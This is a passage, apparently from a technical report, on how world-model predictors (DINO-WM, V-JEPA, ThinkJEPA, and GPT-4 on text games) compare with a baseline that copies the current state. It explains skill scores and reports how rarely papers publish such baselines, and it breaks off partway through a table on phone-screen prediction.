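S cancels, so it doesn't matter which average the read-out uses. The per-patch and per-dimension read-outs also divide the same total error by different numbers of rows. For DINO-WM, the per-patch read-out has 196 rows per image and the per-dimension read-out has 384. Switching between them multiplies both A and B by the same constant, which cancels in A/B and leaves the skill unchanged.

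Suppose a model in the toy example predicts one of the two changes correctly and misses the other. Its total squared error is 4, so it scores 0.97 per patch and 0.99 per dimension. Copying has a total squared error of 8, so the model's skill is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 on both read-outs.

The proof doesn't cover pooling, because pooling changes the errors. Suppose another model predicts every change correctly, but its value for channel A is always 1 too high in patch 1 and 1 too low in patch 2. Its total squared error over the six predictions is 12, which gives a skill of 1 − 12/8 = −0.5. After pooling, the two errors cancel and the skill is a perfect 1. Errors in real models cancel less neatly, and pooling lowers DINO-WM's skill in PushT from 0.81 to 0.74. Researchers have to decide whether errors that cancel across the image matter for their purpose.

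Surazhsky and colleagues checked the result on 18 predictors, half trained and half with random weights. A single predictor's per-patch and per-dimension scores differed by as much as 1.86, but its two skills never differed by more than 0.0002.

### What untrained predictors score

With random weights, DINO-WM's predictor explains slightly more than half of the variance per dimension, scoring 0.54 in PointMaze and PushT and 0.53 in Wall. Meta's retrain uses the same architecture, and its predictor scored 0.55, 0.54 and 0.53 before training. All six untrained predictors would pass a threshold of 0.5.

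These networks' errors are 8.5 to 32.4 times as large as copying's, so the networks are not simply passing their input through and benefiting from the high score that copying gets. The same predictions also score below zero per patch, between −0.14 and −0.57.

The per-dimension score rewards even a constant forecast for matching the usual difference between channels. In the toy example, suppose the forecast is 3.5 for channel A and 12.5 for channel B in every patch and frame. Its total squared error is 156, the same as guessing the per-patch average, so it scores 0 per patch. But it scores 1 − 156/492 = 0.68 per dimension, only because channel B is usually higher than channel A and the forecast reflects that.

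The same score for real latents follows from the two floors:

constant's per-dimension score = 1 − (1 − per-dimension floor) / (1 − per-patch floor).

For DINO-WM in PointMaze, copying scores 1 − 0.0156/0.0535 = 0.71. Across both versions of DINO-WM and all three environments, copying scores between 0.60 and 0.71, always higher than the untrained predictor.

The untrained DINO-WM networks get this credit because each layer of the predictor adds its output to its input, so the channels' usual levels can reach the end of the network even with random weights. Surazhsky and colleagues didn't test what else gets through. JEPA-WM's predictor places randomly initialised layers between its input and output, which is probably why it scored only −0.01 to −0.03 per dimension before training. LeWM's untrained predictor scored −0.04.

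Pooling can make the same random network score far worse. In PointMaze, DINO-WM's untrained predictor scores −119 with pooling, because pooling leaves so little variation to divide by. Its skill against copying is −28 without pooling and −89 with it, so it does clearly worse than copying either way.

Given these results, an untrained network is also a poor substitute for copying as a reference. In PointMaze, training could remove 90% of the untrained predictor's squared error and still leave almost three times as much error as copying.

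### When the raw score ranks models backwards

Accounting for the floor reverses the ranking of the two navigation models described earlier, one of which keeps the observation in one piece while the other splits it into four. The four-piece model has a higher raw score than the one-piece model (0.94 vs. 0.87) but lower skill (−4.45 vs. 0.82).

Splitting the observation may raise the floor as patches do, since any fixed differences between the pieces raise copying's score. This would explain why the four-piece model's raw score is so high. It can't explain the negative skill, because the spread cancels out of the skill calculation, so the model's errors were larger than copying's.

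The exact value of −4.45 is less reliable than its sign. Copying leaves only 1.14% of the variance unexplained in the four-piece model, so each extra percentage point that the predictor leaves unexplained lowers its skill by 0.88. In the one-piece model, where copying leaves 72% unexplained, an extra point lowers the skill by only 0.014. It is therefore most important to report an error range for skill when copying scores high.

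For each read-out, the table shows how many of the 197 navigation measurements were worse than copying and how many of those would still have passed a 0.5 threshold.

| Read-out | Measurements | Worse than copying | Worse than copying, but above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece by piece | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| Body state | 98 | 10 | 4 |
| Whole observation | 80 | 15 | 0 |

The absolute threshold worked worst where copying scored highest. It rejected every predictor that lost to copying on the whole observation, where copying never scored above 0.77, but none of those that lost to copying on individual pieces of the observation, where copying scored as high as 0.996.

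### Why the usual defences miss an identity predictor

A predictor that has learned the identity function returns its input unchanged, so its skill against persistence is exactly zero. None of the trained visual predictors that Surazhsky and colleagues tested came close to copying their input, but the methods that keep latents from degenerating during training do nothing to stop a predictor from learning to copy.

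Those methods are meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to nearly the same vector. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that LeWM collapsed without its safeguard. The model's squared prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, and its planning success rate on one task fell from 92% to 2%. Most of the success rates come from only 50 trials, but they fell on all four tasks.

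Researchers use several defences against collapse:

- *VICReg* (2021) penalises any number in the latent that varies too little across a batch of images, and any two that vary together.
- SIGReg, the safeguard in LeWM, projects the latents onto random directions, 1,024 by default. Maes and colleagues penalise the encoder when the values along a direction don't follow a standard bell curve.
- *Delta-JEPA* (2026) trains a second network to work out the agent's action from the difference between two consecutive latents, so the encoder has to record what actions change.
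- Many models take their prediction targets from a second encoder, a slowly moving average of the first, which keeps the targets stable.

All of these act on the latents of real observations, which an identity predictor does not change. The predictor can ignore the action it receives even when the latents contain a lot of information about actions.

With a frozen encoder, training at least pushes the predictor to improve on copying. If the encoder is learning too, there is an easier way to reduce the error, which is to stop encoding whatever changes. Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, explain this with a simplified latent,

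z_t = α_s S + α_d D_t,

where S is the part of the scene that stays the same, D_t is the part that changes, and the two weights set how strongly the encoder represents each. (S here isn't the spread used above.) Copying gets the static part right, so its squared error is

E‖z_{t+1} − z_t‖² = α_d² E‖D_{t+1} − D_t‖².

Halving α_d removes three-quarters of copying's error, even if the predictor doesn't improve. At α_d = 0, copying has no error, yet the latents can still vary greatly between scenes, and their distribution across scenes can match SIGReg's bell curve exactly. A moving-average target encoder doesn't prevent this either, because it slowly follows the first encoder.

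Zhao and colleagues observed the start of this process in a robot model that used a moving-average encoder as its defence. The latents passed the usual test, with an effective rank (roughly, the number of independent directions they use) of 77, compared with 1 without a defence. But the share of their variance that came from change over time shrank quickly during training. When Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to errors in predicting change and left out patches that barely moved, success on simulated robot tasks with altered lighting, cameras and backgrounds rose from 30.4% to 36.9%. The gain is modest, but it suggests the encoder had been discarding information the robot needed.

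The shortcut works only when backgrounds differ between recordings. Zhang and colleagues show that when every recording has the same background, encoding only the background can't produce the variety that SIGReg requires. SIGReg alone was therefore enough in their fixed-camera simulations, but on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings with changing scenes, they had to add a term that recovers the action from the latents. So simulations with one fixed background, such as those used for many world models, are likely to understate the problem.

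Models that predict images can also fall back on copying the current one. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) examines models that generate the next computer screen after a click or other action. The generated screens often stayed close to the current screen even when the true next screen was very different, and this happened more often as the true change grew.

Comparing a model with copying can reveal an identity predictor only if the latents change over time. If the encoder discards all change, copying's error is zero and skill is undefined, because the formula divides by that error. Surazhsky and colleagues return no result when the floor is within about one part in 10,000 of the ceiling. A floor that close to 1 is a reason to check the encoder, for example by measuring how much of the latents' variance comes from change over time, as Zhao and colleagues did.

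## How much do trained predictors add to copying?

Trained predictors usually beat copying, but the margin varies widely. On DINO-WM's own test data, its squared error in the patch latents is 81% to 94% lower than copying's. V-JEPA 2, a larger model trained on ordinary video, barely beat copying in a test on household recordings, and it did worse at a horizon of one second.

### The four released models

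Surazhsky and colleagues scored the trained predictors of the four public models on the same data as the floors. The predictors beat copying in 36 of the 38 combinations of model, environment and read-out, including every combination with visual latents. The per-patch and per-dimension read-outs always give the same skill, so only 28 of the comparisons are distinct, and the predictors beat copying in 26 of those.

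LeWM's skill in PushT was 0.96. The table gives DINO-WM's results, without the per-dimension rows.

| Environment | Read-out | Variance explained | Skill | 95% interval for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Pooled | 0.888 | 0.916 | 0.911 to 0.920 |
| | Per patch | 0.997 | 0.942 | 0.939 to 0.945 |
| | Body state | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.969 to 0.980 |
| PushT | Pooled | 0.829 | 0.736 | 0.714 to 0.758 |
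| | Per patch | 0.972 | 0.808 | 0.795 to 0.823 |
| | Body state | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.994 to 0.996 |
| Wall | Pooled | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.875 to 0.909 |
| | Per patch | 0.992 | 0.935 | 0.926 to 0.943 |
| | Body state | 0.996 | 0.824 | 0.789 to 0.852 |

The intervals come from resampling whole episodes. Those for PushT rest on the least data, only 21 episodes.

In PushT, DINO-WM explained 97.2% of the per-patch variance and copying explained 85.4%. Most of the raw score was therefore available without a predictor, but the predictor removed about four-fifths of the error that copying left. Readers need both scores to work out either of these facts.

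The raw score can also rank a good model's results in the wrong order. DINO-WM's body-state score is higher in Wall than in PointMaze (0.996 vs. 0.988), but its skill is lower (0.82 vs. 0.98). The agent in Wall moves so little in one step that copying already explains 97.9% of the variance.

Damping, which shrinks forecasts towards the average without predicting any motion, probably explains little of DINO-WM's advantage over copying. Damping matters most for the pooled latent in PointMaze, which has an autocorrelation of about 0.33. If that latent is stationary, damped persistence removes a third of copying's error, and DINO-WM's skill falls from 0.92 against copying to 0.87 against damped persistence.

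Shrinking every patch towards one shared average would remove only about 1% of copying's per-patch error. Shrinking each patch towards its own average would be a stronger reference, but Surazhsky and colleagues didn't measure it. Even if this second method removed a third of copying's error, DINO-WM's per-patch skill in PointMaze would still be 0.91.

### Two losses on the body state in Wall

Only JEPA-WM and Meta's retrain of DINO-WM did worse than copying, both on the body state in Wall. JEPA-WM explained 95.6% of the variance, but copying explained 97.9%. JEPA-WM's skill was −1.12 (interval −1.47 to −0.83), so its squared error was about twice that of copying. Meta's retrain explained −51% of the variance, and its squared error was about 70 times that of copying.

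Surazhsky and colleagues are not sure that these results are real. With the same code, both models had a body-state skill of at least 0.97 in the other two environments, and the original DINO-WM had 0.82 in Wall. These scores don't rule out a fault that affects only Meta's models in Wall. One warning sign is that the untrained version of Meta's retrain had an R² of about −689,000 on this target, which they could not explain. They checked these two models' planning success against the published figures only in PushT.

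If the predictors' losses to copying are real, the training objective may be responsible. These models learn to predict the body state and the visual latent together. The visual latent has 384 numbers per patch, so body-state errors may make up too little of the total training loss for training to reduce them. Surazhsky and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same models predict the body state well in PointMaze and PushT. But in Wall, a predictor's error must be as low as about 2% of the variance to match copying, so a small error left by training would matter more there.

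### DINO-WM's image tables with a row for copying

Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with four other models by decoding each model's predictions into images and scoring them with LPIPS and SSIM. Three of these (R3M, ResNet and DINO CLS) are world models built on other pretrained encoders that each reduce the image to a single vector. The fourth, AVDC, generates video with a diffusion model. The comparison didn't include a copying baseline, so Surazhsky and colleagues added one.

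Surazhsky and colleagues first had to establish what the published scores measured. Zhou and colleagues discuss the scores alongside pictures of open-loop rollouts and don't state a horizon, but the only part of their released code that produces these scores predicts a single step from true frames. When Surazhsky and colleagues ran that code, they got the PushT scores given earlier, which are close to the published ones.

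Each cell in the table gives the published score, followed by its skill against copying in parentheses.

| Method | PushT, LPIPS | Wall, LPIPS | PushT, SSIM | Wall, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.007 (0.80) | 0.0016 (0.93) | 0.985 (0.57) | 0.997 (0.78) |
| Copying | 0.0352 (0) | 0.0236 (0) | 0.9654 (0) | 0.9862 (0) |
| DINO CLS | 0.039 (−0.11) | 0.004 (0.83) | 0.973 (0.22) | 0.996 (0.71) |
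| R3M | 0.045 (−0.28) | 0.008 (0.66) | 0.956 (−0.27) | 0.994 (0.56) |
| AVDC | 0.046 (−0.31) | 0.030 (−0.27) | 0.959 (−0.18) | 0.983 (−0.24) |
| ResNet | 0.063 (−0.79) | 0.002 (0.92) | 0.950 (−0.44) | 0.996 (0.71) |

DINO-WM clearly beats copying in every column. On PushT LPIPS, all four rivals do worse than copying the previous frame. Without the copy row, that column looks like a ranking of five working predictors. DINO-WM ranks first either way, but beating rivals that do worse than copying is weaker evidence than beating working predictors.

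DINO-WM's advantage over copying held in the half of the PushT test with the most motion, so still backgrounds don't explain it. Its skill there was 0.83 on LPIPS and 0.68 on SSIM, slightly higher than over the whole test. The advantage depends on the amount of training data. A version that Zhou and colleagues trained on only 200 recordings, instead of 18,500, had an LPIPS of 0.056 and did worse than copying on both metrics.

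The evidence against the rivals is weaker, partly because Surazhsky and colleagues wrote down beforehand how they expected DINO-WM to compare with copying, but noticed the rivals' losses only afterwards. They also couldn't confirm how Zhou and colleagues tested AVDC, which has its own code.

Each published score comes from a single batch of test data, so it may be noisy. DINO-WM's LPIPS in PushT is 0.007 in one of the paper's tables and 0.005 in another. DINO CLS scored worse than copying by 0.0038, less than twice that difference, so the gap could be due to chance in the batch. The other three scored worse than copying by wider margins.

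The decoder is a more serious problem, because copying doesn't need one. DINO-WM's decoder adds little error, as its oracle score showed earlier. Nobody has published an oracle score for the rivals, and compressing an image into one vector probably makes it harder to reconstruct. The rivals' decoded predictions matched the next frame less closely than the previous frame did, but the error may come from reconstructing the image rather than from the prediction.

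The planning results in Zhou and colleagues' paper support this more cautious reading. In PushT, the R3M model reached the goal in 42% of trials, although its predicted images were worse than copies. A predictor that had learned nothing about change could not have guided the planner that well. In Wall, by contrast, the ResNet model had almost the same LPIPS skill as DINO-WM (0.92 vs. 0.93) but reached the goal in 12% of trials, compared with 96% for DINO-WM. Skill on whole images is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is useful for planning.

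We also don't know how well copying would do on the hardest tasks. On a task with loose particles, DINO-WM's LPIPS was 0.035, 56% lower than the best rival's 0.080. Surazhsky and colleagues left out the environments with deformable materials, so this result has no copy baseline.

### V-JEPA with its predictor removed

Comparing a model with copying is simpler when the task is to recognise the future instead of generating it. Maheshwari built such a test from 704 first-person videos of household tasks, with 27,000 trials. In each trial, the model is given a clip of one to seven seconds and must pick which of eleven candidate clips, each one to four seconds long, shows what happened next. All the candidates come from the same video, so recognising the room doesn't help, and none overlaps the given clip. Guessing would be right 9.1% of the time.

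The model predicts the next latent and picks the candidate whose latent is closest, using the error measure from its training. Maheshwari then repeats the trial without the predictor, so the model picks the candidate that most resembles the clip it was just shown. The encoder, the candidates and the error measure stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the predictor.

| Model | With predictor | Without predictor | Difference | Skill |
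|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.736 | 0.444 | +0.291 | 0.52 |
| V-JEPA 2, 600 million parameters | 0.437 | 0.396 | +0.041 | 0.07 |
| V-JEPA 2, 300 million parameters | 0.424 | 0.396 | +0.028 | 0.05 |
| LeWM | 0.201 | 0.208 | −0.007 | −0.01 |
| DINO-WM | 0.136 | 0.315 | −0.179 | −0.26 |

All five differences are statistically distinguishable from zero, even after allowing for the similarity of trials from the same video.

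Both V-JEPA 2 models were right more than four times as often as guessing, but nearly all of that accuracy came from the encoder and the continuity of the video. The V-JEPA 2.1 predictor added about ten times as much as the predictor of the smaller V-JEPA 2. The V-JEPA 2.1 encoder was only slightly better, with 44.4% accuracy without a predictor, compared with 39.6% for the smaller model. Most of V-JEPA 2.1's improvement therefore came from its predictor, which a table of accuracies alone would not show.

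Maheshwari has no separate control for the larger V-JEPA 2 and compares it with the smaller model's encoder, so the larger model's extra 0.041 may partly reflect a better encoder. The smaller model's result is a better measure of what a V-JEPA 2 predictor adds.

On average, trained predictors are slightly more accurate than copying, but they are less accurate at the shortest horizon. The table gives accuracy by the length of the clip to be predicted.

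| Horizon | V-JEPA 2.1 | Its encoder alone | V-JEPA 2 (300 million) | Its encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.824 | 0.554 | 0.452 | 0.500 |
| 2 seconds | 0.719 | 0.409 | 0.420 | 0.366 |
| 3 seconds | 0.638 | 0.344 | 0.388 | 0.297 |
| 4 seconds | 0.590 | 0.308 | 0.361 | 0.258 |

At one second, the smaller V-JEPA 2 model was less accurate with its predictor than with copying. The larger model also did worse than copying at that horizon, scoring 0.448. At four seconds, the smaller model's predictor raised accuracy by about 0.10. Its average gain of 0.028 therefore depends on the mix of horizons, and more than a quarter of the trials were at one second.

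Whether the smaller V-JEPA 2 loses to copying at one second also depends on how much video it has watched. It beat copying by 0.416 to 0.369 after a one-second clip but lost by 0.452 to 0.556 after a seven-second clip. Maheshwari warns against interpreting the effect of clip length, because the wrong candidates from earlier in the video lie further from the right answer when the clip is longer, which makes them easier to reject. This helps copying more than it helps V-JEPA 2. The point at which V-JEPA 2 starts to beat copying may therefore depend as much on the choice of candidates as on the model.

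DINO-WM's negative result is only illustrative. Its predictor was trained on a simulated block-pushing task and takes that task's actions as input. Household videos have no such actions, so Maheshwari gave the predictor zeros, along with images unlike any in its training data. The version without the predictor needs no actions, so the comparison is unfair to the full model. LeWM has the same problem. In the earlier results, DINO-WM beats copying by a wide margin on its own kind of data, which suggests that a predictor can do harm outside the conditions it was trained in.

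V-JEPA 2.1 had a similar weakness when Maheshwari extended the test. Its predictor can handle about eight seconds of video, counting the observed and predicted clips together. Within that limit, it added at least 0.277 to accuracy. When the two clips together lasted 11 to 14 seconds, it reduced accuracy by 0.137. These longer clips exceeded the predictor's trained range, so the result doesn't show how far ahead such a model could learn to predict.

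Choosing among eleven clips is easier than forecasting accurately, because a predicted latent can be far from the truth and still be closer to the right clip than to the other ten. So even V-JEPA 2.1's large gain doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate enough for a robot to plan with.

### Open-loop rollouts on robot video

Most of these tests cover only one prediction step, but *ThinkJEPA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an open-loop comparison with copying. The ThinkJEPA model is a V-JEPA predictor with extra guidance from a vision-language model, which receives the same opening frames and supplies general knowledge about the scene. One of the paper's tests uses BAIR, a collection of videos of a robot arm pushing objects. The models receive five frames and predict the latents of the next fifteen in three steps of five. Copying repeats the latent of the first five frames at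 each step.

| Method | Distance from true latent | Skill | Cosine distance | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 86.4 | 0 | 0.430 | 0 |
| DINO-WM | 71.7 | 0.17 | 0.323 | 0.25 |
| V-JEPA predictor | 68.7 | 0.20 | 0.301 | 0.30 |
| ThinkJEPA | 67.0 | 0.22 | 0.285 | 0.34 |

All three models beat copying. ThinkJEPA is 19.3 units closer to the truth than copying is. The ordinary V-JEPA predictor accounts for 17.7 of those units, and the guidance from the vision-language model accounts for only 1.7.

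ThinkJEPA's skill of 0.22 on BAIR isn't directly comparable with DINO-WM's 0.81 in PushT, because the BAIR score is a distance, whereas variance explained uses squared distance. If ThinkJEPA's distance were the same fraction of copying's in every video, its squared-error skill would be 1 − (67.0 / 86.4)², or about 0.40. The tasks also differ, so the rest of the gap doesn't show which model is better. Because the choice of metric can change the score this much, a report of skill needs to name the metric.

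ThinkJEPA's evaluation also tests whether forecasts improve on the observed latents alone, which is a different baseline from copying. The models receive the first half of a simulated scene, such as a row of dominoes, and a classifier then predicts whether two objects will touch. The classifier was right 73.8% of the time with only the latents of the observed half, and 74.1% with the V-JEPA predictor's forecast of the second half added, a difference of about four videos in a test of 1,200. ThinkJEPA reached 75.4%. The predictor clearly improved on copying in the BAIR latents, but here its forecasts added almost nothing to what the classifier could already infer from the observed half.

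### Why skill can rise while accuracy falls

Forecasts and copying both usually become less accurate at longer horizons, so skill can go up or down. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from recordings of a robot arm. The model predicts the force 0.1 and 0.4 seconds ahead from camera images, the arm's position and force sensor readings. Copying repeats the last force reading.

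The first three rows of the table give variance explained. The ρ² row gives the score of damped persistence, calculated from copying's score assuming the force is stationary.

| | Familiar tasks, 0.1 s | Familiar tasks, 0.4 s | New tasks, 0.1 s | New tasks, 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Copying | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Damped persistence, ρ² | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
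| Skill against copying | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Skill against damped persistence | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On familiar tasks, the model's score falls from 0.72 to 0.47 as the horizon lengthens, while its skill against copying rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The force is harder to predict at 0.4 seconds, but copying the last reading becomes less accurate even faster, which gives the model more room to improve on it.

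Damping accounts for much of this apparent gain. For familiar tasks at 0.4 seconds, copying's score of 0.24 implies an autocorrelation of (1 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.62. Damped persistence would then explain 0.62² = 0.38 of the variance. The model's skill against that reference is

(0.47 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.14,

less than half its skill against copying. At 0.1 seconds the same calculation gives 0.12, and the difference between 0.12 and 0.14 is small enough to come from rounding in the published scores. On new tasks the skill still rises, from 0.09 to 0.14.

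The choice of reference matters even more for a model with less training data. Tan and colleagues report that the score on new tasks at 0.4 seconds grew from 0.39 with 800 training episodes to 0.51 with 4,258. The model trained on 800 episodes scored higher than copying's 0.31, a statistically significant difference, but lower than the 0.43 that damped persistence would score. A researcher who tested it only against copying might conclude that it had learned something about how forces develop, even though a forecast with a single fitted number might have done better.

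The damped scores are estimates, since Tan and colleagues didn't test that forecast. The estimates assume a stationary series, which is doubtful because contact forces are zero for long periods and then jump, and their average differs between tasks. Fitting ρ on the training episodes and scoring the damped forecast directly would take very little work and would replace the estimates with measured scores.

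The results have also changed. According to Surazhsky and colleagues, the current version of the paper reports only the 0.4-second forecast, which scores 0.43 on familiar tasks and 0.47 on new ones, while copying scores 0.23 and 0.31. This lowers the forecast's skill against copying to 0.26 and 0.23. Its skill against damped persistence would be only about 0.08 and 0.07.

Copying can also use information that a model lacks. Tan and colleagues tested a version that received only camera images, and it explained 18% of the variance in force on familiar tasks at 0.1 seconds. It did much worse than copying, which used the true force reading. The negative skill here reflects a missing sensor. More training wouldn't have fixed this, since the camera-only version did no better on new tasks with five times as many episodes.

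The same thing happened with the arm's position. Tan and colleagues predicted it 1.6 seconds ahead on two robots and compared the error with that of assuming the arm stays still. On the first robot, the error was 1.5 cm for the full model, 3.8 cm for the still-arm assumption and 8.2 cm for the camera-only model. On the second, the full model's lead was smaller, with an error of 2.3 cm against 3.3 cm for the still-arm assumption.

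A model's advantage over copying can also depend on how it predicts many steps ahead. In a simulated environment where a finger pokes an object, Tan and colleagues tested two ways of predicting the object's position 16 steps ahead. Assuming that nothing moved gave an error of 0.21, in units of the arena's size. Chaining 16 one-step predictions reduced the error only to 0.19, while a separate part of the model trained to predict 16 steps ahead directly reduced it to 0.10. Testing only the chained predictions would have suggested that the model had learned almost nothing about the object's motion.

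Skill doesn't consistently rise or fall as the horizon grows. It rose in the force forecasts and for V-JEPA 2, but for V-JEPA 2.1 it fell from 0.61 at one second to 0.41 at four. The V-JEPA 2.1 predictor added about the same number of correct answers at both horizons, but copying made more mistakes at four seconds, so the predictor removed a smaller share of them. OccWorld's driving forecasts lost nearly all their skill between one and three seconds. A one-step result such as DINO-WM's 0.81 therefore can't show how the same model would compare with copying in a long rollout.

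### How many papers report a baseline

Surazhsky and colleagues checked 20 recent papers on world models for a simple baseline, such as copying the last frame or always predicting the same value. They counted any score or plotted curve that compares predicted observations or latents with the true ones, but not training losses or task success rates.

| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
| No prediction score | 6 |
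| A prediction score with no simple baseline | 11 |
| A prediction score with a caveat, but no measured baseline | 2 |
| A prediction score with a measured baseline | 1 |

Tan and colleagues' paper is the one with a measured baseline. The 11 papers without one include those that introduced DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, and one that describes a software platform for reproducible tests of world models. One of the 11 gives the score for decoding the true future latent, which is an upper limit for the predictor, but doesn't give the score for copying. The six papers with no prediction score evaluate their models by whether an agent completes its task, which is reasonable and needs no copy baseline.

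The survey is small and could have missed baselines in code repositories or supplementary files. Some papers outside it, including the one on ThinkJEPA, report a copy baseline. The figure of 1 in 14 is therefore a rough estimate of how common copy baselines are, but it makes it unlikely that they are routine.

A model may beat copying even if its paper doesn't report a copying baseline. Surazhsky and colleagues later tested models from three of the 11 papers, and all three beat copying on every visual read-out. These models have public weights and working code, so they may be better than average. For most of the other papers, nobody has measured copying on the same data. The survey shows how often readers lack the information to judge a prediction score, but not how many of those scores come mostly from persistence.

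## Do text and web world models repeat the current state?

Text and web world models do more than repeat the current state, but they often change things that should have stayed the same. On a widely used text-game benchmark, copying the state would get about 59% of test cases right, and GPT-4 gets 65%. Copying does less well on phone and web screens, where one tap can replace the whole page, but few papers on these models report the score for copying.

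### Language models as world models

A language world model predicts an environment's next observation as text, given the history so far and the agent's next action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that covers seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and desktop computers. The model often reads a screen as an accessibility tree, the text outline of buttons, links and fields that screen readers use. According to *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), other models describe the next screen in words, write code that draws it, or generate an image of it.

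An action leaves most of a page or game state unchanged. Ticking a box on a shopping site doesn't change the menu or the product list, and picking up an apple in a text game doesn't affect the stove. Many actions change nothing, for example because a door is locked or an object is out of reach. A copy of the current text state can then match the next state exactly.

### Static and dynamic transitions

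*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) tests how well GPT-4 predicts static transitions, where the next state is the same as the current one, and dynamic transitions, where something changes. Its 76,369 transitions come from 31 text games about science and common sense. Each state is a structured list of objects and their properties. GPT-4 received the current state, an action and the rules of the game, and had to write out the next state.

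With rules written by people, GPT-4 got 59.9% of dynamic transitions right and 63.5% of static ones. So in more than a third of the static cases, where it only had to return its input, it altered something. Copying gets 0% of dynamic transitions and 100% of static ones. If a share p of the test is static, copying scores p and GPT-4 scores 0.635p + 0.599(1 − p). The two are equal at

p = 0.599 / (1 − 0.635 + 0.599) = 0.62,

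so copying wins once more than about 62% of transitions are static.

That figure is only a rough guide because GPT-4's two scores are averages over games and come from a balanced sample of 2,954 transitions, with up to ten static and ten dynamic ones for each action verb. The natural mix is much more static, with nothing changing in over 85% of the benchmark's training transitions, according to *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). If GPT-4's accuracy on each kind stayed the same, it would score about 63% on a mix that is 85% static, while copying the current state would score 85%.

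GPT-4 sometimes repeated part of the current state when the environment changed by itself after an action. When a player turns on a tap above a cup, the action changes the tap, and the game's rules then fill the cup. GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the dynamic transitions caused directly by actions, but at most 49.7% of those caused by the environment. When it had to predict both at once, it more often left out the environment's changes, for example by turning on the tap but leaving the cup empty.

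### Later results

Wu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same benchmark. They fine-tuned it on worked answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. They didn't report a score for copying, but their overall accuracies imply that 59% of the test cases are static, which gives the first row of the table.

| Model | Static (%) | Dynamic (%) | Overall (%) | Skill against copying |
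|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 0 | 59.0 | 0 |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 | −0.64 |
| With reinforcement learning, simple reward | 73.6 | 33.1 | 57.0 | −0.05 |
| With reinforcement learning, tailored reward | 83.7 | 33.8 | 63.2 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 | 0.14 |

With the tailored reward, the small model comes close to GPT-4 overall, but about 26 of the 30 points it gained from reinforcement learning came from static cases. It mostly learned when to leave the state alone, which is useful, but copying the current state already gets static cases right. Wu and colleagues found that adding static examples to the training data improved static accuracy and lowered dynamic accuracy. Because developers can trade one for the other, an overall score is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the share of static cases.

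Models trained on a particular game now predict it very well. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that fine-tuned open models reached 99% accuracy on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 98% on SciWorld (ScienceWorld), a set of science tasks. Without fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57% on SciWorld, or 73% after seeing three examples. On the shopping site WebShop, where pages are less predictable, prompted models levelled off in the mid-50s percent.

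Average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of steps. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a world model on ALFWorld and split its test observations into two groups. The model exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed cabinet. More training can't fully fix this, because the input doesn't include what is in the cabinet.

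Prompted models can also predict the environment's reply correctly but get the resulting state wrong. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave seven models the current state, an action and the code that executes the action. On steps that changed the state, GPT-5.4 matched the reply 75.7% of the time but the resulting state only 22.7% of the time. The best of the seven got 23.0% of the states right. The models ran without extended reasoning, so the results may understate what they can do.

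### Predicting only the difference

One response is to have the model write only what changes, so that an empty answer means "same as before". Copying is then the default, as it is in the motion network described earlier, which adds a predicted change to the previous pose.

Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. With human-written rules, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.9% on static transitions but fell from 59.9% to 51.6% on dynamic ones. They suspect that the more complicated output format caused the drop. With rules written by a language model, static accuracy rose by a similar amount and dynamic accuracy hardly changed. The break-even share of static transitions with these rules is about 68%, compared with 62% for the original version, so GPT-4 improved relative to copying.

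*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to several steps at once. The model writes a list of edits for each action, and ordinary code applies them in order. The code leaves the rest of the state unchanged, so the model can't corrupt it.

Chae and colleagues built WMA, a web-browsing agent whose world model describes only the important changes to a page, in plain language. These descriptions are short and easy for another model to read, but hard to score automatically. Wu and colleagues therefore used the same web data to predict the exact items that an action adds, removes or updates. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of true changes that the model finds. Reinforcement learning raised F1 from 49.9% to 65.1%, though on a test set of only about 70 examples.

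Scoring only the changes removes most of copying's advantage. A copy predicts no changes, so it gets a perfect F1 when the page stays the same and zero otherwise, and its average F1 is the share of steps on which nothing happened. Wu and colleagues don't report that share, but calculating it would take one line of code.

### Copying a screen

Phone and web screens change more abruptly than a game's list of objects. A tap may flip one switch or open a different page. In *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured copying on such screens while testing LGWM, a latent world model built to detect screens that shouldn't have followed from the agent's action. They trained it on 1.85 million real transitions and gave changed patches eight times the weight of unchanged ones. The scores are cosine similarities with the true screen's latent, where 1 is perfect.

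| | One step ahead | Ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.230 | 0.455 |
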